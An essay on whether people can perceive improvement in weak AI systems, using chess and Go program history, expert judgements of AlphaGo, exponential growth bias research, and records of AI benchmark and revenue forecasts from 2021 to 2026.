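Researchers could measure how well judges and a test with fixed answers each separate two weak systems, then do the same for two systems near human level. The ratio between the judges' sensitivity and the test's doesn't depend on the choice of axis, because stretching the scale changes both sensitivities per unit by the same factor. If judges nearly matched the test on the strong pair but fell far behind it on the weak pair, they would be missing a detectable difference in the weak systems' output. The questions would have to suit each pair, because a test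 that was too hard for both weak systems would barely separate them, and any judge would look perceptive by comparison.

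## In chess and Go, could people see machines improving before they matched human players?

In chess and Go, game results show how capable a program is, so nobody has to judge it. Programs were weaker than the best players of both games for decades, while strong players competed against them and gave opinions on how good they were. We can compare those opinions with the results.

### Ratings without a judge

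Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player gains points by doing better than expected against an opponent and loses points by doing worse. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%. Notes from the University at Buffalo point out that a 200-point gap means the same thing anywhere on the scale, from beginners to champions. It corresponds to a discriminability of about 1, as defined earlier, with game results in place of ratings by judges.

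On the Elo scale, two gains are therefore equal if each new version beats its predecessor equally often.

### Decades inside the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800 points and the highest human rating at 2882. A program from 1957 apparently played at about 800, although AI Impacts could not find the original source for that figure. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902. Programs therefore took about 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of 43 points a year. Ratings then rose by about 47 points a year until 2020, so they show no sign of a long stagnation followed by a leap.

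The 1957 program was also the first that could play a complete game, so chess programs were hardly ever worse than human beginners. Chess can therefore only show whether people notice progress in machines that are below strong players, not in machines that are below every human player.

Go took a similar time. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates beginner-level play to some time before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017, a gap of more than 30 years. The gap may be closer to 50 years, because the program Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968 was already just able to beat a beginner, according to the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016).

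In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) used this history to argue against the idea that the range of human ability is narrow. If machines take decades to get from beginner to champion in one game after another, a more general AI will probably also take some time to get from barely employable to excellent. But image classifiers took only three years to get from the level of untrained people to that of trained people, according to AI Impacts (2020).

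Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did, if it worked more like a brain. Doubling the hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, while doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300, by a very rough calculation.

### Why did the crossing take so long?

Human brains are nearly identical in design, which makes it puzzling that machines took so long to cross the range of human ability. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace addressed this puzzle with an analogy. In a yard of similar rocket cars, some may barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Someone could fix one of those in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries from building a rocket car. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, a weak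 human mind is like the broken rocket car, and its similarity to a strong one doesn't show how hard it is to build either mind.

Scott Alexander had once used Go as an example of a sudden leap, since programs went from never beating a professional to beating one of the best players in six months. Grace's graphs changed his mind. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he considered her explanation and three others:

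- Brains did not evolve to play chess, so beginners may play almost as badly as possible. That fits the record of the 1957 program. But Alexander objected that brains are well suited to driving, and self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.
- Machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which averages out to somewhere in the human range. Alexander found it surprising that the average would land there so often.
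- The human range may really be enormous, perhaps because humans are so far ahead of other animals that there is plenty of room to be worse than Einstein and still better than a chimpanzee.

The range of human skill also depends on which players we count. Beginners differ from champions in training as well as talent, so it would be much narrower among people who have all trained hard.

In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed with a critic that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. His concession was about how long AI takes to cross that range and did not address what people can see.

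### Nine stones, then three

Go has a convenient way to grade a weak program. The weaker side can start with extra stones on the board, and the number it needs for an even game measures the difference in strength. The British Go Journal records these wins by programs against professionals:

| Year | Program | Extra stones |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | 9 |
| 2009 | MoGo and Many Faces of Go | 7 |
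| 2010–11 | Zen | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | 4 |
| 2013 | Zen | 3 |

Anyone who followed these matches could see programs improving while they were still far too weak to play a professional on even terms. The professional who lost to MoGo in 2008 also estimated its strength at 2 to 3 amateur dan. That estimate was at least plausible, since a different program, Zen, earned a 3-dan rating on a Go server a year later.

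The record of such games is only a rough guide to the programs' strength. The website computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots similar games. It warns that the hardware ranged from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors, and that the human players' ranks came from considerably different ranking systems. The handicap a player could give also depended on how well they knew the program. Around 1998, very strong players could win after giving programs 25 to 30 stones, partly because some had learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses.

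Professionals who didn't follow computer Go could miss all of this. After losing to Zen in 2012, Takemiya Masaki said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far." He may not have been following the programs, so his surprise doesn't show that he would have failed to tell Zen from a weaker program if he had seen both play.

Much of the public knew only that no Go program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Winning such a game is a very hard pass-or-fail test, and every program from 1968 until 2015 failed it.

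A straight line through the handicaps in the table reaches zero around the end of 2015, almost exactly when a program beat a professional on even terms. But a forecast based on that line would have been right by luck, because the known programs were still well short of the best professionals. A leading program lost an even match to an amateur, Franz-Jozef Dickhut, in 2014 and again in October 2015.

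### What professionals saw in AlphaGo

Also in October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in private. DeepMind published the games in January 2016 and announced a March match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Professionals then had about six weeks to study the five games and say how strong they thought the program was.

Professional players' estimates of AlphaGo's strength varied. Lee Sedol said at different times that it played like a top amateur and that it was only slightly weaker than he was. Ke Jie, another of the world's best players, compared it to a candidate for professional rank, while Shi Yue thought it was already a professional. "Top amateur" was probably too low for a program that had just beaten the professional Fan Hui 5–0, although he won two of five informal games at a faster speed.

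Most observers agreed that AlphaGo was weaker than Lee Sedol. Kierulf (2016), in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, drew on reviews by stronger players and was "confident" of this. AlphaGo had made mistakes, such as a move that would be right in other positions but not in that one, and Fan Hui had made errors that Lee Sedol was unlikely to repeat.

DeepMind later rated its programs by having them play each other at five seconds a move. The figure for Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, is an approximate reading from a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). The other figures come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues).

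| Program | Elo rating | Expected score against the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 1,900 | |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 3,144 | 99.9% |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 3,739 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 87% |

The World Economic Forum (2017) put the rating of Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. If human and program ratings are on the same scale, the October version would have scored about 4% against him. They may not be, but even if AlphaGo's rating was 200 points too low, it would have scored 11%. The professionals who thought the October version was weaker than the best humans were almost certainly right.

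Their forecasts were much worse. Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, according to the Associated Press reporter Youkyung Lee (2016) in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. That would have been a sensible prediction against the program he had studied, but in March he lost 4–1 to a version rated 595 points higher. AlphaGo had made that gain in five months, while chess programs would take about 14 years at their average pace.

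These observers expected AlphaGo to improve. Lee Sedol said it had not had enough time yet, but that the outcome would be hard to guess in a year or two. Kierulf expected the March version to be "significantly stronger", because DeepMind could train it on more positions and give it more computing power, but he still thought Lee Sedol would win the match. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reports that Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the program that solved draughts, also bet on the human. He pointed to chess, where Deep Blue took eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating the world champion.

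So AlphaGo is a good example of experts failing to foresee a program's progress, but it is poor evidence that they couldn't see how strong the program already was.

The October result had itself been a shock. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, said Go players had expected to wait another ten years or so. But the table puts the October version more than 1,200 points above Crazy Stone. Some of that gap came from AlphaGo's much larger hardware, but it was a real jump in playing strength. DeepMind had developed the program in private, so outsiders could hardly have noticed the steps in between.

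### Looking down and looking up

Most of the experts who judged AlphaGo well were stronger than it. Hajin Lee, a lower-ranked professional, told the British Go Journal that AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan Hui, "but I couldn't tell by how much." Manning lost a practice game to it by about 17 points. He thought he saw a couple of elementary errors but wasn't strong enough to exploit them, and he wondered whether AlphaGo was playing safe because it was ahead. A program that plays safe once it is ahead may win by a small margin however strong it is.

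David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that this is a general pattern. He offers a thought experiment in which grandmasters grade chess programs' moves, starting in 1970. Their grades would have ranked the programs roughly correctly for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have started to fail, because the moves they preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Manheim gives no records of grandmasters' grades, but there is good reason to expect this result, because a player usually has to know a better move to see that a move is a mistake.

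Game results don't have this asymmetry. A master rated 2,400 should score 99% against a program rated 1,600 and 99.99% against one rated 800, and it would take hundreds of games to tell those two programs apart by results alone. Against programs rated 3,200 and 4,000, the master should score 1% and 0.01%, which is equally uninformative. Handicaps can help in both directions, since the weaker player can take extra stones. But against stronger programs, the master loses the ability to read the moves.

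Once a program beats people in every game, their results against it reveal little about further improvement. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still, but a player who had lost every game to Master would presumably have done the same against Zero. DeepMind measured the difference by having the two programs play each other, and Zero won 89 games out of 100.

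Even a professional of the highest rank could misread a game in progress. Late in the first game of the March match, the commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, called it "very close", while DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was sure AlphaGo was winning, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. Lee Sedol then resigned. One comment in one game is weak evidence, but it is the kind of error we would expect if Manheim's argument is right.

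### Can players guess strength from a game?

In a proper test, players of many levels would estimate the strength of both weaker and stronger players. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The closest is Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*. They had 24 players with an average rating of 1564 play eight short games each and then rate the opponent's strength from 1 to 7. The opponents were a person rated 1136, a program called Maia that imitates players rated around 1100, and the chess program Stockfish at a low setting and at full strength. Here is how the players' own ratings correlated with the strength they saw:

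| Opponent | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Person | −0.43 |
| Maia | −0.54 |
| Stockfish, low setting | 0.00 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 0.35 |

Better players gave the two weak opponents lower marks. They also tended to give full-strength Stockfish higher marks, though with 24 players that correlation could easily be due to chance.

This could mean that better players see weakness more clearly, or that people compare opponents with themselves. If they do, a grandmaster might give a 1 to everything rated below 1500 and so record no difference between a terrible program and a mediocre one. We can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment, because its two weak opponents were about equally strong. The players also knew whether they were winning, so their marks may reflect the result more than the moves.

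Players did miss a great deal when judging opponents stronger than themselves. Full-strength Stockfish is rated above 3600, far higher than any human, yet players thought they were facing a person in 12 of the 48 games against it.

In *4 dan or 6 dan?*, an informal test on a Go forum in 2018, the 4-dan amateur Uberdude posted games between European players of 4 to 6 dan and invited people to guess the ranks. Perfect guesses would score 28 and random ones about 14. A 3-dan player scored 14. Another player, who admitted to being far too weak to tell, guessed 5 dan every time and scored 16. The best score was 18, by a 1-dan player who was told the answer after each game. All of them were weaker than the players they were judging, and Uberdude had pointed out in advance that their failure wouldn't show that stronger players would fail.

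A single game may also contain too little information for anyone to judge a player's strength. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes software that estimates a player's rank group. Given 15 games from different players in a group, it was right 87.5% of the time in Go and 81.5% in chess. Given 15 games by one person, which is closer to what a judge usually sees, it was right only 63.2% of the time in Go and 60.4% in chess. AlphaGo's reviewers had five games, so it isn't surprising that their estimates ranged from top amateur to professional.

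### Looking up outside games

Most work has no opponent to beat, so people can't always rely on a result instead of their own judgement. Manheim's best example is an AI that correctly finds cancer in a scan where no doctor can see it. If the AI is graded against doctors' opinions, it is marked wrong, and its score falls because it has improved. Only someone who checked on the patient later would discover that it was right. In mathematics, by contrast, people can check a proof they could never have found.

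Public voting on chatbots looks like another case of judges no longer being able to see differences between the best systems. Users read two answers and pick the better one, and their votes produce ratings much like Elo. In March 2026 the leading chatbots were within 25 points of each other. A 25-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated chatbot about 54% of the time, which one person would hardly notice. There were also reports that ordinary users could no longer see progress.

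Close votes between new chatbots can't establish that the chatbots had surpassed their judges, because rival companies' models may have been about equally good. A fair test would compare an old model with a new one that is known to be better.

The questions may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the best chatbots. A user who gets good birthday messages from two chatbots might still see a difference after asking both to plan a complicated journey and trying to follow the plans.

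*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of chatbots reflect their expectations more than the chatbots' performance. The study measured performance with an AI judge, which it checked against three human raters, so that measure also depended partly on judgement. If the finding is right, expectations could hide gains in weak systems as well as strong ones. People who expect a chatbot to be useless may keep rating it that way after it improves, and people may also miss an improvement if they already expected the chatbot to be excellent.

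## Does surprise at new AI models show that earlier gains were missed?

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol astonished people who thought they knew what the system could do, and this has happened again with later AI systems. Some writers take such astonishment as evidence that people had missed the progress leading up to it. They argue that people who had seen the earlier gains wouldn't have been surprised by the latest one.

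The inference is weaker than it sounds. Surprise shows that a prediction was wrong, and a prediction combines a belief about how good systems are now with a belief about how fast they are improving. Suppose a system's capability is c today and rises by g each year, while an observer believes that these figures are ĉ and ĝ. After t years the observer will have underestimated the system by

(c − ĉ) + (g − ĝ)·t

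The first term is an error about current capability, and the second is an error about growth. Failing to see what today's systems can do directly causes the first error.

Here is an invented example. A system solved 5 problems out of 100 last year and solves 10 this year.

| Observer | Thinks it solves now | Expects next year | Next year's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed this year's gain, expects doubling | 5 | 10 | 20 |
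| Saw the gain, expects another 5 problems | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Saw the gain, expects doubling, but growth speeds up | 10 | 20 | 40 |

All three observers are surprised, but only the first missed a gain.

The two errors can be connected, because people judge growth partly by looking back. Someone who learns that the system now solves 10 problems, but wrongly thinks it solved 9 last year, will expect slow growth. Telling people the current score rules out an error about the current level, but they may still underestimate growth because they missed earlier gains. Ruling that out would require telling them the past scores too.

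### ChatGPT was a new way to use an older model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Many of them had never talked to a language model and were amazed. The timing fits Yudkowsky's account rather well, because the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that the best models passed the average person on technical tests in late 2022.

But the underlying technology already existed. OpenAI had adapted ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, and programmers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020. ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and answered plain questions. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back.

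Most people amazed by ChatGPT can't have misjudged GPT-3, because they had never tried it. Those who had tried it and found it useless may have judged its answers correctly, because GPT-3 could answer badly even when a better prompt would have produced a good answer. OpenAI's staff saw a similar effect in 2026, when changing two settings tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

The new interface explains only part of the surprise, because OpenAI had also trained the model to hold a conversation, which was a real gain. To find out whether people had missed earlier gains, researchers would have needed to survey regular GPT-3 users before and after the release, but nobody seems to have done so.

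### Underestimating growth that is plain to see

People also underestimate growth when they have the exact figures. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who define it as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". People with this bias expect a quantity that doubles every year to rise by roughly the same amount each year.

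Wagenaar and Sagaria published a well-known experiment on this in 1975. They asked people to continue series that grew by a constant factor, without calculating. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the result. If the true series is multiplied by eᵇ at each step, people act as if they multiply by

α·e^(βb)

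where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. Take a quantity that doubles every year. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, people would multiply it by only 1.15 a year. After ten years it would be 1,024 times its original size, and they would expect it to be 4 times.

When people extended the series one year at a time, they used the same multiplier at every step, and they did no better when they estimated the final year directly. They seem to have understood that the growth compounds but greatly underestimated its rate.

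Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with 20 seconds for each problem. Other students saw the same rise in three numbers or in seven. The correct continuation of this series was about 8,100. Curves fitted to the students' answers imply estimates of about 780 from those who saw three numbers, 440 from those who saw five, and 320 from those who saw seven.

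More data made the answers worse, possibly because the students looked at the first few differences, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together. Nobody has tested whether the same effect makes someone who follows every AI release more surprised than someone who checks once a year. The students could read every number, so they can't have failed to perceive the level.

The size of the bias depends heavily on how the information is presented. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that the bias is much smaller for falling series. Studies of epidemics found that the wording and the chart also affect it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people told that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median forecast of 15,000, when the right answer was about a million. Those told that cases doubled every three days, almost the same rate,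 said 256,000. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that forecasts were close to the truth when people saw the data on a logarithmic scale.

The bias can also affect how people judge the past. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. People who are asked today how good chatbots were in 2019 might make the same mistake.

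Test scores can grow exponentially only while they are low, because they stop at 100%. On the S-shaped curve that item response theory uses, steady gains in capability multiply a very low score by a nearly constant factor but add nearly equal amounts to a score near 50%. Exponential growth bias should therefore cause the largest errors, relative to the score, when systems are weak. These errors would look just like the pattern Yudkowsky described, even among people who knew every score exactly.

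### What did the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 know?

Forecasting contests provide better evidence than anecdotes about astonishment, because participants write down their predictions beforehand. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from the platform Hypermind. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had introduced it that year in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, writing that such problem solving "remains beyond the capabilities of computers". The best score at the time was about 7%.

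According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it rose to 67.5%.

The forecasters probably hadn't misjudged the current level of performance. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), recalled that the site plotted the current scores next to the questions, and suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters' predictions down. There was also little published progress on MATH to miss. Google's Minerva alone raised the record from 7% to 50%, and its results came out on the date the forecasts were for. The forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too high the day before.

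The largest study of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on the risks in question and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four outcomes in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
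|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Whether these were errors about growth depends on what the participants knew when they made their forecasts, and Steinhardt's account gives some indirect evidence of that. In the first stage, around July, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, and Steinhardt concludes that they hadn't foreseen it. So they were wrong about the level because their information was out of date, not because they had read a model's answers and underestimated them.

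By the final stage, around October, at least one participant knew of the 50.3% result. This person noted that forecasters had predicted 12.7% and took the miss as a warning not to underestimate future progress. Another had seen GPT-4's MMLU result months before it was public and declined to forecast that question. The participants' knowledge therefore ranged from out of date to well ahead of the published record. The tournament is good evidence that they underestimated progress, but we can't tell from it how much of their error came from misjudging growth.

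*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong in 2023. It must have been too low, since the highest cost so far can only go up. Forecasting how much companies will spend on training a model doesn't require judging the quality of its answers.

### Forecasts made with the current score in hand

A survey of forecasts for 2025 comes closer to testing this directly. The organisers gave 421 participants the best current scores on five AI tests and asked them to predict the best scores at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was too high, at 88% compared with a result of 80.9%. The only large underestimate was for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks,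 where participants expected 62% and the result was 82%.

These participants were given the level in writing and didn't have to perceive it, so their error on Cybench must have concerned growth or something else that affects published scores. Some explained that the tasks were very hard, without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, which would be a mistake about companies' behaviour rather than about capability.

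Most participants had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their accuracy shows that people can foresee large gains in systems that do poorly on a test, at least if they have the scores and are inclined to expect progress. The general public might not have done as well.

In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression, based on casual conversations, that AI researchers were even worse at forecasting than the Hypermind participants. When researchers made formal forecasts for small rewards, they did fairly well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites his experiment as showing that both experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, but doesn't mention this difference between researchers' casual remarks and their formal forecasts. Steinhardt's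 own forecasts for 2023 were also close, with the MATH score slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU score somewhat above it.

People who know the current score can still forecast badly, especially when the test is small. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast how AI models would score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

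A commenter on the report pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If GPT-5.2's true success rate were 14%, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The record is also the best of many models' attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely. Luck may therefore explain part of the jump, but probably not most of it.

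### Sometimes growth really does speed up

Participants in the 2025 survey also forecast that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $16 billion. It was $30.4 billion. Measuring revenue requires no judgement of model quality, so this error does not show whether participants had noticed the models improving.

Exponential growth bias doesn't fully explain the low forecasts either. Many participants assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. Epoch AI estimates that revenue started at about $6.4 billion, higher than the figure the survey gave. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times, so someone who knew the starting figure and extended the trend correctly would still have forecast far too little.

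Forecasts of time horizons show the same thing. In April 2026 the best model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 1.5 hours. The expert panel had that figure and expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

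The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate that Kwa and colleagues had found for 2019 to 2025. The panel as a whole therefore seems to have expected the old exponential trend to continue, rather than the straight-line growth that people with exponential growth bias would expect, but the trend had become faster.

The writer Benjamin Todd made a similar error and later explained it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress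 most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

One reason he gives is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, not a failure to notice a gain, but it turned out to be too cautious.

It is especially hard to argue that *AI 2027* overlooked progress. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI advancing to superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. The scenario had overestimated progress, most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%.

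In November 2026 they were surprised in the other direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario. That acceleration is a narrower measure than the one they had graded in February, and METR's estimate is uncertain. But less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such an acceleration had been less than 4%.

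The expert panel also came to expect slightly more impact from AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They were learning from events, as we'd expect whether they had missed earlier gains or only underestimated growth.

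### Were the weakest systems the most surprising?

If people miss gains mainly in weak systems, the largest surprises should come where scores started lowest. Six one-year forecasts from 2021 and 2025 allow a rough check of this. OSWorld is a test of simple computer tasks.

| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Share of the gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
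| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 98% |
| MATH | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 13% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 74% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 57% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 127% |

Leaving out FrontierMath, surprise tends to be greater on tests where starting scores were lower. But a lower score has more room to rise, so forecasts can miss by more. The last column adjusts for this by showing the share of the actual gain that forecasters expected, and by that measure the tendency almost disappears. Leaving out SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters expected too large a gain, both their best and worst forecasts by this measure were on tests with starting scores below 10%.

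The forecasters' success on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to 24%. The organisers later updated the scores they showed participants, and those who answered after that had to predict a much smaller gain. The huge error on MATH depends on a result published on the final day. The table covers only six tests and two different groups of forecasters, so it can't settle the question, but it doesn't support the claim that weak systems are especially surprising.

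The 2022 tournament doesn't support it either. The best MMLU score was already higher than the best MATH score, but the superforecasters gave the eventual MMLU result a slightly lower probability than the eventual MATH result. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because MMLU is multiple choice and guessing alone earns a fair number of marks.

The same people overestimated a very immature technology outside AI, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters both here and in AI, so their better record on AI may be partly due to general optimism about technology.

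The best evidence for a special problem at the low end is Todd's second explanation of his errors. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd knew the scores, so he saw the gain but gave it too little weight, which is the second of the three failures described at the start. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected this and took the faster trend seriously.

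One person's recollection is weak evidence, and the correction depends on how we choose to measure capability. But the mistake is easy to make, because a rise from 2% to 4% is barely visible on a chart of scores from 0 to 100.

Some of the largest surprises were about milestones, for which forecasters can't be given a current score. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, although he was following the FrontierMath scores closely. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. He misjudged how far away the next milestone was, and he could have done so even if he had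 noticed every earlier gain.
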